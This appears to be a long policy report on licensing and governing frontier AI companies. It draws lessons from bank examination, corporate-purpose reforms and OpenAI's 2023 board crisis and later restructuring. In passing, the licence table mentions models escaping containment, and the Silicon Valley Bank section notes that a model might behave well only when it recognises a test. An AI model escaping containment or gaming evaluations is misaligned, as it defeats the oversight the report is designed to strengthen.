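The MONITOR Act's verification organisations would face the same temptation if developers chose and paid them. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the industry. The regulator could provide a stronger safeguard by assigning a verifier to each company and collecting the fee itself.

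### A sample licence

A company licence for AI developers might include the following conditions.

| Condition | How examiners would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Fit managers:** the regulator approves the chief executive, the directors and the head of safety | Interviews, and records of how each person handled past incidents | Few candidates have run anything comparable |
| **Duty to the public:** directors may not approve a step that they believe creates a serious risk of severe harm to outsiders | Board papers, and private interviews with the staff who briefed the board | Directors can avoid recording what they believe |
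| **Containment:** models under test cannot reach outside computers, and the company reports every escape | Computer logs, and attempts by the examiners to break out | Few people have the skills to do this well |
| **Security:** the model's weights are safe from a specified kind of thief | Unannounced break-in attempts by outside experts | A thief may use a method the experts did not try |
| **Reserve:** the company can survive three months without selling its main product | Accounts, and a yearly rehearsal of a halt | The money cannot go to safety research |
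| **Public service:** hospitals and water companies get early access to security tools | A published grade that affects later approvals | Early access can leak to attackers |
| **Open doors:** staff may speak to examiners without permission | Confidential interviews with current and former staff | Staff who own shares may keep quiet |

Of the license conditions, the duty to the public is closest to purpose reform. A Delaware public benefit corporation has a similar but looser duty. Only stockholders with large enough holdings can enforce it, and they rarely see the board's papers. An examiner would see those papers and would not need to own shares. The containment and security conditions are ordinary industry-wide rules. The reserve is intended to ease the pressure from investors and competitors that makes stopping expensive.

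### Evaluators already inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outsiders who do some of an examiner's work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and likened them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. This improves on the terms of METR's review of the August risk report, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

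In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A bank examiner is in a stronger position than an evaluator such as METR. Statute gives examiners the power to inspect, so a bank cannot end an examination or narrow its scope, and obstructing one is a crime. Senior examiners must usually wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. A similar rule for AI would partly address Karpf's worry that evaluators will apply for jobs at the companies they watch. Most importantly, an examiner's agency can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas an AI company can carry on after METR publishes a warning.

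The evaluators can tell the public what they find, which is one advantage they have over bank examiners. Regulators keep bank grades secret partly because a bad one could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. AI developers have no depositors, so a licensing law could make most grades public and withhold only details that would help an attacker.

Voluntary access also leaves out companies that don't agree to it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies welcomed the leading companies' promises of transparency but objected that these promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them at every AI company.

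### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners with full legal powers can still fail to prevent a collapse. Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve, which had supervised Silicon Valley Bank, published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr first blamed the bank's directors and managers. Senior managers' pay had depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. When the bank's own model showed that it was taking too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

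But the examiners had seen many of the problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had criticised its plans for meeting withdrawals in 2021 and its governance in 2022, and they were still preparing an enforcement action when it collapsed. The bank had tripled in size in two years, and its supervisors were slow to treat it as a large bank.

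A licensing law for AI could reduce such delays by attaching automatic consequences to findings. For instance, a company that left a serious finding unresolved for 60 days could lose permission to start new training runs until it fixed the problem. Banking has had a similar rule since 1991, which requires regulators to restrict a bank as its capital falls. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank could leave its losses on the bonds out of its official capital, which looked ample until the end. An AI developer's test results could be just as misleading if its model had learned to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

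Nobody can count the failures that bank examiners have prevented, so one bank's collapse doesn't show that examination is useless. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, pointed out that the review was the work of a single board member and called for an independent one.

Barr attributed part of the failure to a change in attitude at the Federal Reserve. After Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, senior officials pressed for lighter supervision, and staff felt they needed more evidence before acting. The heads of an AI licensing agency could weaken it in the same way without changing the statute. Fixed rules on when a licence lapses would limit that danger, as well as the favouritism that worries the Center for American Progress. But they would also give the agency less freedom to respond to unforeseen threats.

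## How to tell which constraint binds, and what earlier legal changes show

A licence could work whether competition or company law limits restraint, but it is among the most demanding reforms. A legislature that knew which limit was binding might need only a simpler reform.

If the binding constraint is company law and the votes it gives investors, companies with different charters should act differently even when they face the same competitors, but if it is competition, they should act much alike. It may also be that managers want little restraint in the first place.

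| What to look at | If company law binds | If competition binds | If managers want little restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies with different charters but the same rivals** | They act differently | They act alike | They differ with their managers, whatever the charter |
| **A change in one company's duties** | Its conduct changes | Little changes | Little changes unless someone enforces the duty |
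| **A rule that makes rivals hold back** | The company does only what the rule demands | The company goes further than the rule demands | The company does only what the rule demands |
| **Private reasons for not waiting** | Legal advice about directors' duties | Forecasts of lost customers, staff or funding | Few signs that anyone considered waiting |

A rule that binds rivals usually binds the company too, so a company that shows more restraint afterward may only be complying. In the earlier example, competition kept a company's safety spending to 6 units. Suppose a new law makes every developer spend at least 5, so rivals that had been spending less must spend more. If the company then goes from 6 to 9, the law didn't require the increase, and relief from competition is the likely reason. If it stays at 6, something other than competition was probably holding it back.

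Two ordinary Delaware corporations might behave alike because they have the same legal duties, so similar conduct doesn't prove market pressure either.

### Why the comparison is hard to make

Founders choose their companies' charters. Suppose founders who want to spend 8 units on safety form public benefit corporations (PBCs), and founders who want to spend 3 form ordinary corporations. The PBCs will spend 5 units more on safety even if the charter has no effect.

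Voting control causes a similar problem. A founder with most of the votes can accept lower profits without risking dismissal, as craigslist's owners did, or can rush when other shareholders want to wait. The company's conduct may then reflect the founder's preferences far more than the law.

A dominant company whose customers have nowhere else to go can pay for precautions that would ruin a smaller rival. Someone who studied only that company might conclude that competition doesn't matter, even though it is the binding constraint on everyone else in the industry.

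Managers' own explanations can't settle the question either, since those who never wanted to wait can blame lawyers or rivals.

A better test would compare companies subject to a legal change they didn't choose with similar companies the change didn't affect. No such study of AI companies is available, but company law has changed in other industries.

### Permission to consider other people

More than thirty American states have constituency statutes, which allow but do not require directors to consider employees, customers, communities and other groups when deciding whether to sell a company. States began adopting them in the 1980s, amid concern that hostile takeovers would eliminate jobs.

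Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, looked at how directors used that permission in 110 sales of listed companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. Each sale was worth at least $50 million and governed by one of 17 states' statutes. Private equity firms buy companies to raise their financial returns, often by cutting jobs, so directors who cared about employees had good reason to ask for protections. The researchers read the sale agreements and the documents sent to shareholders before the vote.

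The directors did bargain, and in 78% of the sales they got the buyer to improve its offer. Shareholders received an average of 30% more than the earlier share price. A company's executives together gained an average of $60.6 million on their own shares and $24.5 million in other payments. But 97% of the agreements put no limit on firing employees. None protected suppliers or creditors, and only one protected customers, through a promise to respect the company's existing privacy policy. About two-thirds included a promise to maintain, typically for a year, the pay and benefits of employees who stayed, but almost always denied employees the right to enforce it.

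The 2013 sale of the food company Heinz shows how little protection a softer promise could offer. The documents for shareholders called Pittsburgh the global home of the Heinz brand. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh. Heinz's executives gained about $394 million from the deal, in 2020 dollars.

Bebchuk and colleagues did not compare these sales with sales in states that had no such statute. Their main conclusion doesn't require that comparison, because a statute cannot have produced many protections if there were hardly any where it applied. Their sample leaves out companies that weren't sold because their directors wanted to protect employees. They reply that directors with such concerns would often have sold and negotiated protections instead. This is convincing for layoffs, which a contract can limit, but less so for harms that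 are hard to describe in advance.

The statutes raised the legal limit on generosity, but directors made almost no use of the change. Bebchuk and colleagues attribute this to incentives, since directors and executives gained from a higher price and had no significant stake in what happened to employees afterwards. They considered and rejected other explanations, including the need for shareholders' approval and uncertainty about what the statutes allowed. In the formula *R* = min(*W*, *L*, *C*), the managers' own wishes, *W*, seem to have been the smallest term. This weakens the case for the mildest version of purpose reform, which depends on directors wanting to use their freedom.

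### A promise from 181 chief executives

In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 large companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business association. It committed them to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement didn't change anyone's legal duties, so the signatories' later conduct is a test of whether executives who say they want to serve others do so.

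Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, doubted that companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement had adopted a new purpose. They had already called the statement mostly for show. They looked for signs of a new purpose in the governance guidelines, bylaws, directors' pay and other documents of 136 listed signatories. Fortune (2021) reported that the Business Roundtable strongly objected to their methods. A company can change its conduct without rewriting its bylaws, so records of what signatories did are better evidence.

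Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, used such records. They compared 141 listed signatories with other listed companies, giving more weight to those that resembled the signatories in traits such as size and industry. In 2018 and 2020, signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal rule in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. The overall gap did not shrink after companies signed, even when they compared 2017 and 2018 with 2020 and 2021. However, two years is a short time to look for improvement, and these two included a pandemic.

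Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that the statement's signatories had higher ratings for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and that signing predicted further improvement in the ratings for employees and communities. Signatories were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing is a meaningful signal because a chief executive who doesn't share the statement's values runs a greater risk of being caught breaking it.

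The two studies reach different results partly because they measure different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had better ratings, but they cite research suggesting that ratings reflect how much a company discloses more than how it behaves. It is harder for a company to improve its record of violations by publishing a longer report. Leaving Russia is also actual conduct, but the difference between signatories and other companies was small. If signing mainly reveals what executives already believed, as Dammann and Lawrence suggest, it can help investors choose between companies without making any company behave better.

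The signatories may have had room to be generous despite their poor record. An earlier draft of Raghunandan and Rajgopal's study, which National Law Review (2020) summarised, found that they had larger market shares than their competitors but worse operating margins, so they may have had less money to spare than their market shares suggest.

### Listed public benefit corporations

PBCs with publicly traded shares would be a closer comparison for Anthropic. The Associated Press names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade, and the software company Veeva Systems. There are a few others, but all are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

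Veeva is the most useful of the three for a test because it went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and became a PBC in 2021. A researcher could compare its conduct before and after the change, since its business and many of its customers stayed the same. But Veeva chose to convert, and a company that is already becoming more public-spirited may be more likely to do so.

Even if all three companies improved, that would be weak evidence that the PBC form helped. If each had an even chance of improving without it, all three would improve by chance one time in eight. Their experience is also a poor guide to companies with dangerous products, because a maker of glasses rarely has to decide whether to hold back a product that might harm millions of strangers.

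### Workers on German boards

Germany offers a better test of whether it matters who sits on the board. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the executives. Until August 1994, nearly all stock corporations had to let workers elect at least a third of the supervisory board. A reform then abolished this requirement for new stock corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones.

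*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compares stock corporations founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after it. Founders had little chance to plan around the change because politicians agreed to treat old and new companies differently only at the last minute. The paper finds no sudden rise in new companies after the cutoff, and an older company could not escape its worker directors by registering again as a new stock corporation. The comparison therefore largely avoids the problem of companies choosing their own rules. As a check, the paper also looks at limited liability companies founded in the same years, which the reform didn't affect.

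Higher pay would be an obvious sign that worker directors were powerful. The study estimated that they raised a company's pay by 0.4 to 2.3% relative to what similar workers earned elsewhere. None of these estimates was clearly different from zero, and the main comparisons ruled out an effect above about 4%. Companies with worker directors also owned more buildings and equipment, and produced 2 to 8% more per worker. Critics had predicted the opposite because they expected investors to put in less money if workers could claim the returns.

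Results elsewhere are similar. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report small wage gains and larger productivity gains after Finland gave workers a right to representation in 1991. A study of large French companies found much the same after a 2015 reform. Taken together, ten major reforms in European democracies had no significant effect on wage growth or national income, though these estimates are much less precise.

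Jäger and Schoefer suggest three reasons for the small effects. Worker directors are almost always a minority, so shareholders' directors can outvote them. Many European workers already had an informal say in decisions. Unions and labour laws may also have dealt with problems that worker directors would otherwise have tackled.

The reform doesn't show how investors or customers would respond to a costly change in a company's purpose, because it seems to have cost companies little. According to NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment*, an earlier version of the German study found no apparent loss of profits or of access to outside finance.

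### Compulsory spending in India

India went further by specifying an amount. Since 2014, it has required companies above certain sizes to spend at least 2% of their average profits over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. According to *The Political Economy of India's Corporate Social Responsibility Reforms* (2025), the duty applies to any company with annual profits above 50 million rupees (about $625,000), and to others with large enough sales or net worth. At first a company could explain why it had spent less. Amendments in 2019 and 2021 removed that option, made companies set aside any unspent money, and introduced larger fines, capped at about $125,000.

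*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* compared companies near the law's thresholds and found that those the law covered lost a substantial part of their market value relative to the others around a crucial step in the law's adoption.

It also had benefits. *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2022) found that reported social spending rose substantially, and that most companies spent a significant amount even if they had previously spent nothing. Because companies might have relabelled other expenses, the paper also compared similar districts that received different amounts of the new money. Each million rupees (about $12,500) spent on education led to 138 extra student-years of enrolment, at roughly $90 per year.

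But Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that companies which had already been spending voluntarily cut back after the law took effect and advertised more. An earlier summary by Columbia Business School put the fall at 33% among companies that had spent more than 2%. These companies probably cut back because spending helped them stand out less once everyone had to do it. One executive complained that giving, formerly "a big reputation builder", was now "just about legal compliance".

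The summary also reports that total social spending fell, whereas Chhaochharia and colleagues found an increase. Later government figures support the increase and show that most companies met the 2% requirement despite fairly light enforcement. More recent research suggests that companies that began above 2% may raise their spending further if the law leaves them enough choice. The early cuts may therefore have been temporary.

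These results still don't fit well with the view that competition was holding these companies back. If it had been, a company already spending 3% should have been able to afford more once its rivals had to spend 2%. Instead, many of the big spenders seem to have lost a reason to be generous. The same could happen to the race to the top in AI. If a law made every developer let in outside evaluators, a company could no longer attract recruits by being the first to do so, and might put less effort into making the evaluations useful.

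### Whether compulsion did more than permission

India's spending rule, which specified an amount, had the largest clear effect of these changes, shifting a great deal of money to charitable spending. Directors who were allowed to protect employees rarely did, and workers who held a third of board seats had little measurable influence on pay. The comparison is rough, because job protections, wages and charitable spending are different outcomes, and the studies come from three countries. But it suggests that changing who sits on a board is not enough to change its decisions if the new members can be outvoted.

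India put its rule in company law, but the rule applied to every company above the thresholds, including competitors. Because it was both a purpose reform and a common rule, we can't tell from its success which feature mattered, or conclude that purpose reform works better than common rules. It also resembled a tax, since companies could comply by paying for a school, for example, without changing their products or production methods.

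The evidence counts against a law that only gives AI companies' directors more freedom. It also suggests that directors chosen to represent the public would need a majority, a veto or some other power to stop a release. A third of the seats might still help them learn what the company was doing, and the Finnish results suggest that sharing information can be valuable in itself.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

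Under India's rule, a company with average profits of $10 billion would owe $200 million a year, far less than the $3 billion cost of the delay in the earlier example. Evidence that companies can bear a modest cost therefore doesn't show that they could give up several months in a race. A rule based on profits would also require nothing from a start-up that lost money every year, even if its models were dangerous.

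AI executives may also be more willing to use their freedom than the directors who sold companies to private equity firms. Many of those directors were about to leave, and the harm would fall on employees they no longer managed. The head of an AI company usually stays after a release and could also be harmed by a disaster. Some AI executives have publicly asked for a slower pace. If they mean it, *W* is higher at their companies, and a permissive law could have more effect there than it did in the 110 sales.

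But employee directors at AI companies may be a weaker check than German worker directors, who mainly represent wage earners. Many AI staff also have the stakes in future profits that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns about, so giving them board seats could strengthen the pressure that the reform was meant to resist.

A test like the German one would be very hard to run on frontier developers. There are only about five, so a cutoff date or size threshold might leave two on one side and three on the other, and the companies also differ in their founders, investors and products. Researchers will have to judge which constraint binds mostly from individual decisions, by looking at who wanted to wait, who objected, and whether the objection concerned the law, money or a rival's next model.

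## OpenAI: a charitable mission under market pressure

OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to a charitable mission when they dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, and investors could not vote them out. If company law is what limits restraint, they should have been unusually free to act. Within five days they reversed the decision, and most of them agreed to leave.

### A charity in control of a company

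OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for frontier models, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees joined under an agreement that gave the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

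Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. The cap for the first investors was 100 times, so someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Its directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose, and most of them had to be independent, meaning they owned no stake in the company. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

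Unlike the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI's board did not have to balance the mission against investors' returns. It could have paused development for a year, and an investor who sued over the lost profits would have had a very weak case.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members, the smallest possible majority, voted to dismiss Sam Altman. They were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In a statement that Fan and Nguyen quote, they said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The four also removed Greg Brockman as chairman. They wanted him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's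 largest investor, heard the news only minutes before the public.

By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the board to bring Altman back, and news outlets reported that the board was considering it. Talks on his return failed on Sunday, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab at the company. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, so only three directors still supported the decision.

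OpenAI announced a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman and Brockman were back in their jobs on Wednesday 22 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, whom the staff's letter had proposed, became its chair, and the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. The departing directors won some concessions. Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct, and neither he nor Brockman got a seat on the new board, though Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

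| | What they could lawfully do | What they did or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| **The directors** | Dismiss the chief executive, choose another and stay in office | Kept Altman out for five days, then gave way |
| **Microsoft** | Hire OpenAI's staff and keep using the technology it had licensed | Offered every employee a job |
| **Other investors** | Refuse to buy more shares, or bring a weak lawsuit | Pressed for Altman's return, considered suing and began to withdraw from a planned share purchase |
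| **Employees** | Resign and join a competitor at once | Nearly all threatened to go to Microsoft |

The market put pressure on the board partly through contracts and employment law, and the directors' opponents did not need a vote or a court order. The planned purchase of employees' shares gave the staff a large financial reason to want Altman back. Their threat to leave was credible because California law voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Microsoft's licence also helped the opponents. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told an interviewer that the company could carry on the work without OpenAI, saying "we are below them, above them, around them".

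If the staff had left, the charity would have controlled a company with few people able to build a model or study its dangers. The staff would have continued their work at Microsoft, which has no charitable mission. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". A charity's board can lawfully take that view, but the likely result here was a change in who leads the race, which is also what Favaro and Clark expect if one company pauses.

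### Why the board dismissed Altman

Many people assumed at the time that the board thought Altman was moving too fast. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who described a conflict in which Altman and Brockman favoured commercial products and Sutskever's allies favoured the nonprofit's mission. But Shear said during the crisis that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

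The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and the directors who commissioned the review had gained their seats because the old board was defeated.

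In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said the directors kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the memo's evidence had come from Murati. He also testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that witnesses at the 2026 trial again called Altman dishonest.

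This testimony supports the reason the board first gave. Candour matters for safety because directors can't judge whether to release a model if they can't trust what they are told about it. But no one has shown that the board wanted to delay a particular model and that Altman refused. The crisis is therefore good evidence of who held power at OpenAI, but not of whether its directors could have chosen restraint.

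### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the business on its own. Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose supporters include former OpenAI employees, points out that the nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

Investors had given OpenAI strong reasons to restructure quickly. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank could cut a $40 billion commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

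But because a charity controlled it, OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it operated. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

Critics doubted that this was enough. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, argued that Delaware law lets a PBC's directors choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed them. The attorneys general would still supervise the nonprofit, but it might no longer be able to carry out their orders. Dorff and Whitmer wanted the company's charter to put the mission above profit. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI said that an earlier petition from nonprofits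 and labour leaders contained "serious misconceptions" about its commitment to its charitable purpose.

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake that CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. New share issues have since reduced the foundation's stake to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to about 23.3%. The foundation's control is unaffected because it comes from a special class of shares with the sole right to appoint and remove the PBC's directors.

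The conversion also removed the caps on profit, which leaves the charity better off unless OpenAI does very well. Suppose the caps would have let investors take $300 billion in total. If the company eventually paid out $200 billion, the charity would have received nothing under the old terms, but its 26% stake would now bring it $52 billion. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the charity would get $260 billion instead of $700 billion. With that cap, the new terms are worse for the charity if the total payout exceeds about $405 billion. The charity can receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference.

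Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. OpenAI can now turn to other suppliers, so Microsoft has less power over it than in 2023. But the size of that commitment makes it harder for OpenAI to give up revenue.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's plans for more than a year before issuing a Statement of No Objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta set out his terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the statement and the memorandum. The one it considers most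 important requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding matters of safety and security.

This is much stricter than Delaware's ordinary PBC law. In the earlier example of a delay that costs stockholders $3 billion but saves the public far more, the directors of an ordinary PBC could release the model on time. OpenAI's directors would have to leave the stockholders' loss out of the decision, so they should wait.

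They could still get around the rule by arguing that losing $3 billion would harm the mission itself, because a less careful developer might take the lead. They could also treat the release date as a commercial question that the rule doesn't cover.

Under the other terms, the nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a product, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the PBC's board meetings as an observer, not a director. The nonprofit also had a year to appoint at least two directors who do not sit on the PBC's board. The attorneys general get 21 days' notice of major changes and regular meetings with the nonprofit's board and senior staff.

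The two boards can still share most of their members, who would then be checking their own decisions. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman might count as an attempt to do so, but it failed, which supports Weissman's conclusion.

These terms might have made some difference in 2023. Stopping one release would anger staff less than dismissing a popular chief executive, and a committee that followed a written rule could explain its decision more easily. An attorney general could also defend the committee in court if the company ignored it, but an attorney general cannot stop employees from resigning or make investors buy shares.

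It is also unclear how a court would enforce the terms. Bonta's November 2026 suit over the attack on Hugging Face relies on laws that apply to any business, so it probably won't settle the question.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

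On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed the case. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business.

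Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to The Decoder (2026), the judge thought substantial evidence supported the verdict. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, so Musk's chances are probably poor.

The verdict exposes a difficulty for private plaintiffs, though it does not settle whether OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose. A company can drift from its mission in small steps over many years, so a donor may have little to complain about at first and may be too late to sue once the drift is obvious. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, which is another reason to rely on public officials.

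OpenAI's defence is also relevant to the choice between the two reforms. Its lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race. A defendant has good reason to blame competition, but investors had set deadlines for the restructuring, which suggests that OpenAI did need to restructure to raise money.

### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026. It said that some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and mentioned the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). On 8 December, Brockman said 2027 was the most likely year for a listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting'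 Greg Brockman on going public*).

The prospect of a listing is already affecting OpenAI's priorities. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo of 3 December in which Brockman told staff that their most important measure would be "time-discounted revenue", which gives less weight to later revenue. If the value of revenue halved every six months, for example, $100 million arriving in two years would count as about $6 million. Brockman also told staff to plan around six months instead of two years, and to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it.

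Safety research would do badly by this measure, since most of its benefit is indirect or goes to other people. Brockman made exceptions for some long-term work, such as drug development, and a company can fund safety research without expecting it to earn money. But the memo gives managers a reason to question any precaution that delays a product.

OpenAI also badly needs cash. It expects to use up $45 billion this year, compared with the $25 billion it planned in February. Constantin reports that it is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. At this year's rate, that money would last a little over five months. Its revenue was nearly 20% below target at the end of November. If the foundation keeps its special shares after a listing, new stockholders will not be able to remove the directors, but they could still sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' stock and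 make it more expensive for OpenAI to raise money.

### Three ways to read the case

One reading is that market pressure outweighed the directors' legal powers. In 2023 they had every power they needed and still lost to people who had no vote. Two years later OpenAI removed the caps on profit, as its investors wanted. Lévesque attributes the same tendency at the other leading AI companies to their need for capital.

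Even if this reading is right, common rules might not have saved the board. Rules on testing or pace would also have applied to Microsoft's new lab, so the staff could not have escaped them by moving there. But the staff would still have been loyal to Altman and had an interest in the share sale. Common rules would do more to help a board that wanted to delay a model, because investors would have less reason to fear that a competitor would release one first.

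The board may also have lost because it handled the dismissal badly. It accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example, surprised its largest investor and lost the support of one of the four directors who had voted for the decision. WilmerHale's conclusion that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal fits this reading. If that reading is right, we can learn little from the crisis about either competition or company law. A better explanation from the board might have won over some employees, but the share sale would still have given them a reason to want Altman back. The most plausible reading of the events of 2023 seems to be that the board mishandled the dismissal and that the staff's financial interests made its mistakes much more damaging.

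The restructuring is better evidence because investors and the charity wanted different things, and the attorneys general had to decide what to allow. On this third reading, the law held OpenAI to its mission, but late and only in part. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general preserved that control and put the mission first in safety decisions, but they allowed OpenAI to remove the profit caps and let directors balance the mission against profit in all other decisions. They had leverage because OpenAI needed their consent before its investors' deadlines. They had no such leverage in November 2023, because Microsoft and the employees needed no one's consent and the crisis ended before a public officer could have prepared a case.

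## Anthropic, Google and xAI: different charters, the same rivals

Comparing OpenAI with its rivals gives a rough idea of how it might have behaved under another charter, which its own history can't show. The rivals recruit similar researchers and sell to many of the same customers, but they have different legal forms.

| | Legal form | Who holds the power to choose directors |
|---|---|---|
| **Google DeepMind** | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders |
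| **Anthropic** | Public benefit corporation (PBC) with a trust | The trust and the seven founders |
| **OpenAI** | PBC since October 2025 | A charity |
| **xAI** | Benefit corporation from 2023 to May 2024, then an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk |

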